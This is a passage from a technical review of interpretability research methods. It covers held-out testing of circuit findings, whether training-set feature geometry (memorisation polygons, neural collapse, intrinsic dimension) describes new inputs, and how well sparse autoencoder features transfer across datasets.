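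All the generalisation failures were in the ten human-written repositories, which Bai and colleagues attribute partly to the choice of tasks. Human researchers often release demonstration code that works with only one network architecture, while the 20 tasks for AI agents were not tied to a particular architecture. Some of the failures may therefore reflect code that isn't portable rather than findings that don't generalise, so the pattern doesn't show that AI agents produce more general findings.

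A pass is also weak evidence. Suppose a finding holds on only half of all new inputs, and each try uses a random one. It would succeed at least once in three tries with probability 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875, and pass all three runs with probability 0.875³ ≈ 0.67. Human experts who applied the same checklist also found some of the agent's checks too shallow, such as when it checked only that the early layers of a new model had a similar function. Above all, MechEvalAgent checks whether a finding can hold on a new input, not whether the original researchers tried one.

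Another item on the checklist requires error bars, confidence intervals or statistical tests for the main results. All 20 outputs by AI agents and four of the ten by humans failed it. Without such statistics, readers can't tell a small transfer gap from sampling noise, even when the researchers used held-out inputs.

### Ten papers and their evaluation data

Individual papers show more about practice than the audits do. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) introduced EAP-IG, which uses gradients to estimate how important each connection in a network is without ablating them one by one (GPT-2 small has 32,491). *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) adapted an earlier method of this kind to score each connection separately at each token position.

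The table compares these two papers with eight others as an illustration. The ten papers are not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how common held-out testing is.

| Paper | Finding | Discovery data | Evaluation data | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hewitt and Liang | Probes | Labelled sentences | Other sentences from the same source | Fresh sample |
| Makelov and colleagues | SAEs | IOI prompts or web text | IOI prompts with new names, objects and places, some in a new template | Task variant; distribution shift for the SAEs trained on web text |
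| Hanna and colleagues | Circuits | One dataset per task, such as 1,000 IOI sentences | No separate set described; also other tasks | None stated for the main scores; task variants in a further comparison |
| uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso | Circuits from earlier papers | Prompts used in those papers | A large sample of prompts for the same tasks | Worst-case inputs |
| Haklay and colleagues | Circuits | 500 prompts per task | Another 500 prompts per task | Fresh sample |
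| Mueller and colleagues | Circuits and features | Training split | Public and private test splits | Task variant for IOI |
| Enkhbayar | SAE features | Film reviews | The same reviews | None |
| Gao and colleagues | Probes | Training part of each dataset | Separate test part | Fresh sample |
| Moghadasi and Ghaderi | SAE features | 300 IOI prompts | The same 300, by cross-validation | Fresh sample for the classifier but not for the choice of features |
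| Rai and colleagues | Circuits | Prompts in one form of a task | Prompts in that form and in others | Fresh sample and task variants |

The lack of a held-out split in Hanna and colleagues' work may have made little difference to their scores. When Haklay and colleagues ranked connections by importance on three different subsets of IOI prompts, the top 1% of connections differed by only 3.9% on average between subsets. A circuit built from such rankings would probably score about the same on a fresh sample from the same generator, but this comparison doesn't show how it would score on new templates.

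Selecting settings or circuits on the tasks used for evaluation matters more. Hanna and colleagues set EAP-IG to compute gradients at five steps between the original and the altered sentence, a number they justified with tests on three of the six tasks in their main results. The choice probably did little harm, since every setting above two steps gave similarly high faithfulness. To compare circuits across tasks, they then took the smallest circuit for each task with a faithfulness of at least 85%. This rule guarantees each circuit's high score on its own task, so only its score on other tasks is informative.

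Some researchers also exclude prompts that the model gets wrong. Haklay and colleagues did this for IOI, and Mueller and colleagues did it in one of the benchmark's two tracks. Testing only on the remaining prompts doesn't show whether the finding describes what the model does when it makes a mistake.

According to Hanna and colleagues, the ACDC paper measured success by overlap with known circuits. This requires no evaluation inputs, because it only compares two lists of components. If the known circuit is specific to the prompts used to find it, an automatic method can reproduce it perfectly and the result will still fail on other prompts. High overlap can also be misleading on the original task. Among the circuits Hanna and colleagues found with an older gradient method, the smallest one containing at least 90% of the components in the hand-found IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0%.

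### Different customs in different subfields

Researchers who train probes usually follow standard practice in supervised machine learning. They fit the probe on one part of a labelled dataset and report its accuracy on another. This split cannot expose a confounder that is present throughout the dataset.

Circuit researchers often generate prompts from a fixed set of templates and use the same templates to evaluate the circuit. Wang and colleagues used 15 templates for the indirect object identification (IOI) task, while some other tasks have only one. Every prompt in the Greater-Than task follows the pattern of "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", with a different event or year, and the model has to continue with a later year. Even separate prompts for evaluation differ only in the event and the year.

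This custom has practical reasons. Resample ablation pairs each prompt with a closely matched altered one, such as "The keys on the cabinet" with "The key on the cabinet", and templates make such pairs easy to generate. Methods that track token positions also have to average importance scores over many prompts, which works only if a given position has the same role in each prompt. All Greater-Than prompts have the same number of tokens, so the fifth token of one corresponds to the fifth token of another. For IOI, Wang and colleagues identified by hand five token roles that all their templates share, such as the indirect object and the second mention of the subject.

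Haklay and colleagues loosened this requirement with a schema, which divides a prompt into labelled spans of any length. "War" and "Black Plague" can then both fill the subject span despite their different lengths. All prompts must still contain the same spans in the same order, so a sentence that names the years before the event would need a separate schema and a separate circuit.

Long computing times also limit evaluation. When Hanna and colleagues repeated their experiments on two larger models, with 1.5 and 2.8 billion parameters, they measured faithfulness on only 100 examples per task. Measuring faithfulness took longer than any other step, including finding the circuit.

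Researchers usually train SAEs on large amounts of general text, so a task prompt normally isn't in the training data. But when they use task prompts to choose relevant features, those prompts become selection data. Mueller and colleagues dealt with this by using a training split to choose features from public SAEs before scoring those features.

In neural collapse, a classifier's activations for each class bunch around a single point late in training. Early studies mostly measured this pattern on the network's own training examples.

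These practices make the phrase "test set" ambiguous. It can mean a random part of one dataset, new names in an old template, or a different form of the task, so readers have to check how the researchers built each test set.

### The splits in the MIB benchmark

MIB, the benchmark of Mueller and colleagues, has a more demanding design than most individual papers. Its IOI data consist of 40,000 sentences, with 10,000 each in the training, validation, public test and private test splits. Mueller and colleagues generated the sentences from 43 templates, 166 first names, 319 objects and 247 places, and divided both the templates and the words into four non-overlapping groups. Testing a circuit from the training split on any other split therefore involves new wording as well as new names. Each of the other splits is thus a mild task variant and not just a fresh sample, although all the sentences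 still pose the same problem.

The other tasks vary more in size. There are about 75,000 arithmetic questions, with six wordings for each pair of numbers, and 7,500 multiple-choice science questions from an existing dataset. A simpler multiple-choice task about the colours of objects has only 260 questions. If the four splits were equal, each would contain 65 questions, and an accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 65) ≈ 5 percentage points, compared with 0.4 points for 10,000 questions. A transfer gap of a few points could therefore easily be noise on the colour questions, but not on IOI.

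Two other features of the benchmark limit what researchers can choose after seeing their scores. Mueller and colleagues fix the altered sentences for every prompt, so nobody can pick convenient ones for the ablation. They also evaluate circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them, and plot faithfulness against size. One of their two summary scores is the area between this curve and a constant faithfulness of 1, so 0 is best, and a method can't get a good score by doing well at only one favourable size. For IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG scored 0.03 and randomly chosen circuits scored 0.75.

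The track for locating individual variables leaves more room for selection, because Mueller and colleagues report the best layer's score as well as the average over layers. For the variable that represents carrying the one in addition, their best method on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 54% over layers and reached 65% at the best layer. This gap may largely reflect real differences between layers. But if they chose the best layer by its score on the evaluation prompts, the 65% will tend to be too high, as with the best of 12 probes.

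An entire task can also become selection data if researchers keep developing methods on it. They have developed circuit methods on IOI since 2022, and MIB's public splits share some templates and words with Wang and colleagues' original dataset. A new IOI sentence may be held out for a particular circuit even though years of experiments on similar sentences shaped the method that found the circuit. Mueller and colleagues warn that repeated work on the same tasks can produce improvements that apply only to a narrow range of inputs. They therefore included the two multiple-choice tasks, which interpretability researchers had hardly studied.

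## Does feature geometry measured on training examples describe new inputs?

Researchers often measure the geometry of activations on the same examples used to train the network. In that case, a held-out input must be one that wasn't used in training. Training fits the parameters to the training examples, so the activations for those examples may form a pattern that doesn't appear for other inputs.

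### The dimensionality of a feature

Features in superposition overlap, so each has only part of a dimension to itself. Elhage and colleagues measured this share with a score called feature dimensionality:

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

W_i is the vector for feature i, and its length shows how strongly the network represents the feature. Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to length 1. Each term in the sum measures how far feature j extends along feature i. The sum includes feature i itself, so a feature at right angles to all the others scores ‖W_i‖² / ‖W_i‖² = 1. Two features of equal length that point in opposite directions score 1/2 each, and a feature that the network almost ignores scores close to 0.

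Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) call the same quantity "feature capacity" in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. They write it as ‖W_i‖⁴ / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)², which is the formula above with the numerator and denominator both multiplied by ‖W_i‖².

Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, applied the score to training examples. They replaced each feature direction with h_i, the vector of hidden activations that the network computes for training example i:

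D(example i) = ‖h_i‖² / Σ_j (ĥ_i · h_j)²

An example with a high score has much of a dimension to itself, as if the network treated that one example as a feature.

### A network that stores its training examples

Henighan and colleagues trained a very small network on artificial inputs. Each input x is a list of 10,000 feature values. A value is zero with probability 0.999 and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, so about ten features are active at once. They scaled every input to length 1. The network compresses the input to two numbers and then tries to restore it:

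h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

They trained it to minimise the squared error between x and x′ on T inputs, and repeated this for many values of T.

With a small training set, the 10,000 feature directions have no obvious order, but the hidden vectors of the T training examples form the corners of a regular polygon. The squared cosines between one corner's direction and all T corners add up to T/2, so each example should have a dimensionality of 2/T, and Henighan and colleagues measured this value.

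We can work out how such a polygon stores the examples if we assume that no two of them share an active feature. Let r be the length of the hidden vectors and θ = 360°/T the angle between neighbours. When the network receives a training example, Wᵀh gives each of its active features r² times the correct value. It also gives each active feature of the neighbouring example r² cos θ times the value that feature has there. An offset b of −r² cos θ times the feature's value cancels the unwanted output. The example's own features then come out exactly right if

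r²(1 − cos θ) = 1.

For five examples, the squared vector length r² is about 1.45. For 30, neighbouring vectors are only 12° apart and r² has to be about 46. In the experiment, vector lengths peaked at around T = 30. Henighan and colleagues point out that with unlimited numerical precision, the network could memorise any number of mutually orthogonal examples this way.

With a large training set, the network instead represents five of the 10,000 features, arranged as a pentagon, and barely represents the rest. Five vectors of equal length in a pentagon should score 2/5 each, but the measured scores are lower. Henighan and colleagues attribute this to the other 9,995 features, which each add a small amount to the score's denominator. If each had a length of 0.01, for instance, they would together raise the denominator from 2.5 to about 3, and the score would fall from 0.40 to 0.33.

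Between the two extremes, test loss (the error on new inputs) rises and then falls again as training data is added, a pattern called double descent. Henighan and colleagues averaged over four random training sets of each size to check that the rise was not due to chance. The rise is small in their networks with two hidden dimensions, where the loss peaks at about 1.01, while a network that always outputs zeros has a loss of exactly 1 because every input has length 1. They also found regions where more data hurt performance in networks with more hidden dimensions.

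### Replications and a correction

Henighan and colleagues published their paper with comments from two outside researchers who had repeated the experiment. Adam Jermyn found the same sequence of polygon, disorder and pentagon, but the numbers differed:

| | Henighan and colleagues | Jermyn |
|---|---|---|
| Polygon starts to break down | T ≈ 700 | T ≈ 100 |
| Features appear | T = 5,000 | T = 20,000 |
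| Highest test loss | about 1.01 | up to 5,000 |

Neither side could explain the differences. Marius Hobbhahn used a tenth as many features and made each one active ten times as often. He still found double descent and very similar arrangements of features and examples. He also found double descent with other loss functions.

Jermyn then asked what determines the training set size at which features appear. Changing how often each feature is active moved the transition. Changing the penalty on large weights did not, which counts against the idea that this penalty eventually outweighs the benefit of memorising. Networks trained on data with very different activation rates all began to learn features once the training set contained each feature about ten times. If a feature is active in one input out of 1,000, that takes about 10,000 inputs. The curves for different activation rates lined up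 less closely in networks with more hidden dimensions, so the number of appearances may not be the whole explanation.

Jermyn also tested the effect of repeating one training example. Two or three copies made no difference. With five copies in a training set of 30,000, the repeated example took up one corner of the pentagon and four ordinary features took up the others. A network can therefore generalise on most of its data and still store one example individually.

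Later that year, Jermyn, Olah and Henighan corrected part of the original account in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023). They trained with a range of learning rates and found that the disorder at intermediate dataset sizes was partly a failure of optimisation. Memorising gives the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples, when each feature has appeared about 500 times. The threshold of ten appearances therefore describes the solution that the original training procedure reached, not the one that fits the training data best.

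How the network memorises also changes with the size of the training set. Two random inputs share an active feature about 1% of the time, so in a training set of 1,000, each example overlaps with about ten others. Networks can then no longer store each example exactly, and the better-trained ones store clusters of related examples instead. Anthropic presented these results as preliminary and said that this kind of optimisation failure should be much rarer in realistic networks, which have more hidden dimensions.

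### A new input in the pentagon

Henighan and colleagues plotted example dimensionality only for training examples, and used held-out inputs to measure test loss. The polygon is therefore a finding about the training set. The following illustration, which is not from their paper, shows how different the geometry can be for a new input.

Take five memorised examples whose hidden vectors form a pentagon, and choose units in which each vector has length 1. The squared cosines add up to 5/2, so each example scores 1 / 2.5 = 2/5. Now suppose that a new input has ten equally strong active features and shares two of them with one of the memorised examples, which also has ten. The overlap between the two inputs is 2/10 = 0.2. In the simplest network that stores the five examples, the hidden vector of the new input then has length 0.2. Measured against the five training examples, its dimensionality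 is

0.2² / 2.5 = 0.04 / 2.5 = 0.016.

The direction of the new vector makes no difference, because the squared cosines with a regular pentagon add up to 5/2 from any angle.

The network outputs only zeros for this input because the offsets that cancel unwanted output from neighbouring examples are larger than the weak signal from a vector of length 0.2. The squared error is 1, compared with 0 on the five training examples.

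A high score would not have guaranteed success either. A new input with a hidden vector of length 1 would score 2/5 even if the vector fell halfway between two corners, where the network would confuse the input with both stored examples. Low dimensionality on new inputs can show that the network barely represents them, but researchers still need the test loss to find out whether the representation is correct.

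### Neural collapse on training and test images

In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described a similar pattern in classifiers, called neural collapse. Each class's activations bunch around a single point, and the centres of the classes spread out evenly. This happens in the last hidden layer if training continues after the network classifies every training example correctly. They suggested that collapse helps networks generalise.

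Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, tested this by measuring collapse on both training and test images. They used a variance ratio:

(average squared distance of an example from its class centre) / (average squared distance of a class centre from the centre of all classes)

The ratio is 0 under complete collapse. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a single activation takes the values 0.9 and 1.1 on training examples of one class and −0.9 and −1.1 on those of the other. The class centres are 1 and −1, and the ratio is 0.01 / 1 = 0.01. If the activation is 0.4 and 1.6 on test examples of the first class and −0.4 and −1.6 on those of the second, the centres are the same but the ratio is 0.36. A threshold at zero still classifies every example correctly, so a network can generalise perfectly without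 collapsing on the test set.

Hui and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. During training, the variance ratio appeared to approach zero on the training set but levelled off well above zero on the test set. They repeated the comparison with several other networks and four more image datasets, and the test images did not collapse in any of them. They calculated the class centres for each test set from the test images themselves, which is a lenient way to measure collapse because the ratio would have been low even if the test images of cats had bunched tightly around a different point from the training images.

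Hui and colleagues also tested a weaker criterion, which requires only that test images gather around some set of ten points, regardless of class. The images did not meet this criterion either. The researchers had expected the strict version to fail because it would have to hold for training sets of every size, so even a network trained on ten photographs would have to classify every new photograph correctly.

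As Hui and colleagues increased the training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, the variance ratio fell on the test set but rose on the training set. A researcher who measured only training examples would have concluded that collapse was weakening, when it was strengthening on new images. The rise on the training set may be temporary, because they stopped each run when the training loss reached one millionth and expect that with unlimited training the ratio would reach zero on training sets of any size.

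They warn against concluding that lower activation variance on the test set causes better accuracy. Widely scattered activations would produce many wrong classifications, so any network that becomes more accurate on new images will probably also show lower variance.

Collapse can also remove information that other tasks need. Hui and colleagues trained networks to separate vehicles from animals and then fine-tuned them to recognise the individual kinds, such as trucks and frogs. The networks that had collapsed further on the first task did worse on the second. If ten kinds of image collapsed completely to two points, with five kinds at each, a classifier using those points could identify at most 20% of the images.

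### Grokking

In some training runs, a network fits its training examples early, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then abruptly improves on them. This delayed improvement, called grokking, lets researchers compare the same network's geometry before and after it generalises.

*Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (Sakamoto and Sato, 2025) compares training examples with unseen ones. Sakamoto and Sato trained a four-layer network on MNIST handwritten digits, using unusually large initial weights to encourage grokking. They measured how far each example's activations lay from the boundary between two digits. Early in training, the training examples were well separated. The unseen examples had begun to shift towards the correct side on average, but they were so spread out that many were still on the wrong side. By step 100,000, the training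 examples had collapsed to single points, the unseen examples had drawn closer together, and test accuracy was 88%.

This result is compatible with Hui and colleagues' findings. The unseen digits became less scattered without collapsing, and about one in eight was still misclassified.

Sakamoto and Sato also proved an upper bound on how much the scatter within a class can differ between the training set and the whole population of inputs. Ignoring logarithmic terms, the bound is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples in the class. But it also grows with the product of the layers' largest stretching factors, so for a deep network it may be too loose to guarantee much, and measuring the scatter on test examples is more informative.

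A second theorem explains the delay. With a learning rate η and a weight penalty λ, they guarantee a fit to the training data after a number of steps proportional to 1/η, and collapse after a number proportional to 1/(λη). If λ is 0.01, the second number is about 100 times larger, other things being equal. In their experiments, stronger penalties made both collapse on the training set and the improvement on new digits happen sooner, which matches the direction of the theorem's prediction.

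However, collapse on the training set is not a reliable sign that a network has generalised. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, trained a small transformer on half of the possible problems in a modular arithmetic task and kept the rest for validation. Their measure of collapse, which falls as collapse increases, began to fall on the training examples while the network was still only memorising. It fell sharply again when the network started to solve new problems.

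Sakamoto and Sato, by contrast, saw the scatter fall at the same time as grokking. The two studies use different tasks and networks, and they also measure scatter differently. Han and colleagues divide the scatter within classes by the distance between class centres, so their measure can fall just because the centres move apart. Sakamoto and Sato divide by the square of the largest activation vector's length, which adjusts for overall scale but not for the distance between classes.

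Han and colleagues then trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a penalty that prevented collapse, and these networks did about as well on new images as ordinary ones. So a network can generalise without collapsing on its training set. They also describe a hypothetical network that collapses its training examples perfectly but sends new examples to the wrong clusters. Measurements on training examples can't distinguish such a network from one that generalises.

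### Intrinsic dimension

Intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of coordinates needed to describe a set of points without losing much information. Points along a curved wire in a room have an intrinsic dimension of 1, although each point has three coordinates. Activations often have a low intrinsic dimension too. A layer may have thousands of units while its activations lie close to a curved surface with only a dozen or so dimensions.

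A common method, TwoNN, estimates the dimension from each point's two nearest neighbours. Let μ be the distance to the second nearest divided by the distance to the nearest. If the points are spread evenly over a surface with d dimensions, μ has the probability density d·μ^−(d+1). The best-fitting dimension for N points is then

d = N / Σ ln μ_i.

In high-dimensional spaces, a point's two nearest neighbours are at almost the same distance from it. The dimension can therefore be estimated from μ, the distance to the second-nearest neighbour divided by the distance to the nearest. The estimate is 1 divided by the average of ln μ, so an average of 0.5 gives a dimension of 2 and an average of 0.05 gives 20.

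Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, used TwoNN to estimate the dimension of the last hidden layer in 14 image networks trained on ImageNet. The estimates, made on about 2,000 training images, ranged from about 12 to about 25. Networks with lower dimensions made fewer errors on test images, with a correlation of 0.94 between dimension and error. The dimension stayed high in networks that had to memorise shuffled labels.

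As in the toy model, the geometry is measured on training examples, and the held-out images are used only to measure the error rate. The correlation shows that intrinsic dimension measured on training data can help rank networks, but not that new images have the same intrinsic dimension as the training images.

Later work has mostly kept to this design. *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization* (2024) also found that test loss typically rises with the dimension of the training set's activations, for both photographs and medical images. The paper derives an upper bound on test loss proportional to N^(−1/d), where N is the number of training examples and d is the dimension of the activations. Halving that bound takes 2¹² = 4,096 times as much data when d = 12, and about 34 million times as much when d = 25. *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional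 Convergence* (2026) gives a similar explanation. When activations have a low dimension, a training sample of a given size resembles the whole population more closely, so the gap between training and test performance should be smaller.

This theory predicts that geometry measured on training examples carries over better to new inputs when the dimension is low. One could test this by estimating the dimension separately on training and test inputs in the same layer of the same network, but such comparisons are hard to find. There is some evidence that overfitting changes the geometry of training examples. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) reports that Ma and colleagues found that when some labels are wrong, the dimension of the last layer first falls and then rises as the network overfits, while test accuracy first rises and then falls.

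The check would also need care because dimension estimates can be badly wrong. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) tested TwoNN and another standard method on 5,000 points from shapes of known dimension. Both methods underestimated the dimension, and the error grew with the true dimension. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) found that TwoNN, given 500 noisy points, overestimated dimensions between 1 and 8 by factors of roughly 2 to 18. For one shape with a dimension of 1, the estimate was 18.7.

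In *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models* (2024), estimates from the same two methods had a correlation of 0.7 on language-model activations, but methods that agree can still share the same bias. Since the error depends on the number of points and the noise, comparing 50,000 training images with 10,000 test images could show a difference that comes only from the sizes of the two sets. Researchers should at least draw samples of the same size from both.

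### Larger models

Neural collapse in its original form is unlikely in language models. A language model predicts the next token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, so it has far more classes than dimensions, and some tokens are much more common than others. The same text can also have several reasonable continuations, so training cannot bring the error to zero.

Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, looked for partial collapse in 230 small language models, with up to 205 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. They grouped activations by the token that came next and measured the scatter within each group. Larger models and longer training reduced the scatter, and models with less scatter had lower loss on validation text. Some correlation between scatter and loss remained among models that differed only in their random seeds, so size alone does not explain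 the relationship. But Wu and Papyan measured the geometry on the training stories and only the loss on the validation text, much as Ansuini and colleagues did with images.

The difference between training examples and new inputs may also be smaller in large language models, because training often uses most of the text only once. Hui and colleagues note that a network trained for less than one full pass over its data will not show collapse on its training set, because it cannot fit the examples that closely. Text that appears many times in the training data is likely the exception, as in Jermyn's experiment with the repeated example.

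Research on image generators supports this. In *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise step by step. They first analysed a small network with one hidden layer. Its weights stored the individual photographs when they trained it on five photographs of faces, but captured general statistics of faces when they trained it on 10,000. They also proved that a network can store duplicated training images individually while generalising from the rest.

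The two kinds of storage produce different activations. A memorised image strongly activates a few units, whereas a new image activates many units more evenly. In the toy model, by contrast, all the memorised examples share two dimensions and form a polygon. The memorised patterns differ because Zhang and colleagues' theory of memorisation assumes at least as many hidden units as training examples.

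Zhang and colleagues found the same contrast in full-sized image generators, including Stable Diffusion v1.4. They used the standard deviation of the activations to distinguish 500 memorised images from 500 non-memorised ones, with an AUROC of 0.987. In two other generators, the AUROC was at least 0.995. This is the clearest evidence so far that geometry differs between memorised and new content in a large model. However, the researchers compared memorised images with other images that the model produces. Activations for an ordinary training image that the model hasn't memorised might look just like those for a held-out image.

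*A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models* (2024) reached a related result using local intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which an image can vary while remaining plausible to the model. This number is zero if the model can only reproduce the image exactly. Estimates of local intrinsic dimension strongly predicted memorisation in both two-dimensional artificial data and Stable Diffusion.

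Evidence from large language models is less direct. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that these models represent features in strong superposition and that their loss falls with width as a toy model predicts. These results support the general picture of overlapping features, but the paper does not compare feature geometry on training text with feature geometry on new text.

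In *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension*, Arnold (2025) tested whether GPT-Neo models with up to about 6 billion parameters would continue passages from their training data word for word when given the beginning. Among passages with fewer than ten copies in the training data, the models memorised those with a low intrinsic dimension more often, but dimension made almost no difference among passages with hundreds of copies.

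Arnold estimated the dimension from the activations of a different model, BERT, so his results concern which texts are easy to memorise, not how GPT-Neo represents them. All the passages also came from the training data. To test whether the toy model's geometry occurs in a large language model, researchers would need to record the large model's own activations on training passages it saw repeatedly, training passages it saw once, and similar passages it never saw.

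## Do the features found by sparse autoencoders hold on other data?

The features that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds depend on the text used to train it. On other text, researchers can check whether the SAE still reconstructs the network's activations, whether each feature keeps its meaning, and whether the set of features still suits the data. An SAE can do well on one of these checks and badly on another.

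### What an SAE optimises

Training a sparse autoencoder minimises its average loss over the training text, where the loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the features' total activity. A feature therefore reduces the average loss by the amount it reduces the loss when active, multiplied by how often it is active.

If an SAE has room for one more feature, training will favour the candidate that lowers the average loss more. To use invented numbers, a feature that responds to line breaks might be active on 1 token in 100 and lower the loss by 1 each time, an average reduction of 0.01. A feature that responds to a chemical suffix might lower the loss by 5 but be active on only 1 token in 100,000 of web text, an average reduction of 0.00005, so training will favour line breaks. In a chemistry journal the suffix might appear once in 100 tokens, which raises its average reduction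 to 0.05, and training will favour the suffix even though the network under study is the same.

Larger SAEs have room for rarer features but still miss many. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites an example from Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list every London borough, but an SAE with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them.

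### Rebuilding activations on new text

The usual measure of reconstruction is explained variance,

1 − Var(a − â) / Var(a),

where a stands for the activations and â for the SAE's reconstruction. A perfect SAE scores 1, and one that always outputs the average scores 0.

Researchers often test whether features hold on fresh text from the same source as the training data. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets aside a tenth of a web corpus, about a billion tokens, for evaluation. *Aligned Training* (2026) goes slightly further by training sparse autoencoders on one general corpus, The Pile, and evaluating them on another, OpenWebText. Neither test uses text very different from the training data.

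In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) measured larger shifts. They trained an SAE for the language model Qwen 2.5 7B on educational web pages and tested a public SAE for Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the explained variance on four kinds of text.

| Text | Qwen SAE | Llama SAE |
|---|---|---|
| General web text | 0.719 | 0.672 |
| United Nations debates | 0.693 | 0.668 |
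| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.551 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.657 |

Diplomatic English changed either SAE's score little, and chemistry text lowered both scores by more than 0.1. Russian text lowered the Qwen SAE's score severely but the Llama SAE's hardly at all, so the size of the drop depends on the SAE and the model as well as on the new text.

Koriagin and colleagues then trained 1,024 extra features on the errors that the Qwen SAE made on Russian text. Adding them raised the SAE's explained variance on that text from 0.455 to 0.725. The Russian activations therefore had structure that a few active features could describe, but the original SAE lacked those features.

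Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, explain such losses geometrically. Activations vary more along some directions than others, and new text can change which directions those are. Suppose the average squared activation on the new text is 10 along one direction and 2 along the direction at right angles to it. An SAE limited to one direction would do best with the first, leaving an error of 2. If its direction is off by an angle θ, the error grows by (10 − 2) sin²θ. At 30° that is 8 × 0.25 = 2, so the error doubles.

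Lim and colleagues prove a similar result for many dimensions, where the extra error lies between two multiples of the squared misalignment. When they gradually shifted the inputs to a small artificial network, misalignment and reconstruction error rose together. However, the proof concerns the space that the SAE's main directions span, and it leaves out the requirement that only a few features be active.

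### Does a feature keep its meaning?

Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google found that this can give a different answer for each dataset. They ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four sources and looked at single neurons in its last layer. The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The Wikipedia passages that most activated it began with dates and described historical events, and the sentences from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

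Two annotators read the ten sentences that most activated each of 25 neurons, mixed with random sets of ten, without knowing which sets were random. Both found a pattern for 80% of the neurons, compared with 14% of the random sets. But they also found patterns for 82% of randomly chosen directions in activation space, so a clear pattern is poor evidence that a neuron has a special role. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

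Bolukbasi and colleagues say the illusion arises mainly because each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, and because sentences close together in that space tend to be similar. The sentences furthest in any direction are therefore often close together and have something in common, but what they have in common depends on the dataset.

They distinguish global concepts, which become more common along a direction from any starting point, from dataset-level concepts, which become more common along it only within one dataset's region. As a rough test, they checked whether words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This happened for 27% of neuron-word pairs in the novels and 22.7% in the Wikipedia passages, but only 5.9% of pairs moved in the same direction in both. We would expect about 3% if the datasets had nothing in common, so some concepts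 do seem to be global, but most trends did not carry over.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were meant to find cleaner features than single neurons, but the features' labels still come from texts in some corpus. O'Neill and colleagues test labels with a two-stage method from 2024. A language model first writes a label from texts that activate the feature, whether weakly or strongly. The method then uses the label as a classifier. In the detection version, a language model reads the label and a new passage and judges whether the passage activates the feature. In another version, a program ranks passages by their similarity to the label, and the ranking is scored by AUROC.

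If 50 of 100 passages activate a feature, and a judge using the feature's label picks 45 of those and 15 of the others, recall is 45/50 = 90% and precision is 45/60 = 75%. Low precision means the label is too broad, and low recall means it is too narrow. For a held-out test, the passages must differ from those used to write the label. They should also come from more than one corpus, because a label that fits the feature in only one corpus could still score high there.

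Researchers can also start from a known property and search for a matching feature. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, did this for properties such as the first letters of a word or the country a city is in. They picked the feature and its activation threshold on one split of the data and scored the match on another, because a search over up to 131,072 features could find a match by chance.

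The features active on a prompt can change even when the request stays the same. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) tested 27 SAEs on eight language models. They varied 1,000 prompts by adding irrelevant sentences, wrapping the prompts in a different format, or changing punctuation and single words. In every SAE, changes to the context or format had a larger recurring effect on the features than the small edits did. These effects were also predictable. The features that responded most consistently on some variants moved in the expected direction on held-out variants 95.2% of the time, compared with 75.8% for random sets from the same pool of strongly responding features. A label based only on what a prompt asks for would leave out the effect of context and format.

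A good label score doesn't show that the network uses the feature. As Shi and colleagues point out, a feature can be easy to describe even if the network doesn't use it. They also cite experiments in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

### Do the features still suit the data?

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) presents a test that needs no labels, based on a condition that the best set of features for a given text must meet. Roughly, whenever one feature is off, the others must still vary widely. In particular, no feature may be active only when another one is.

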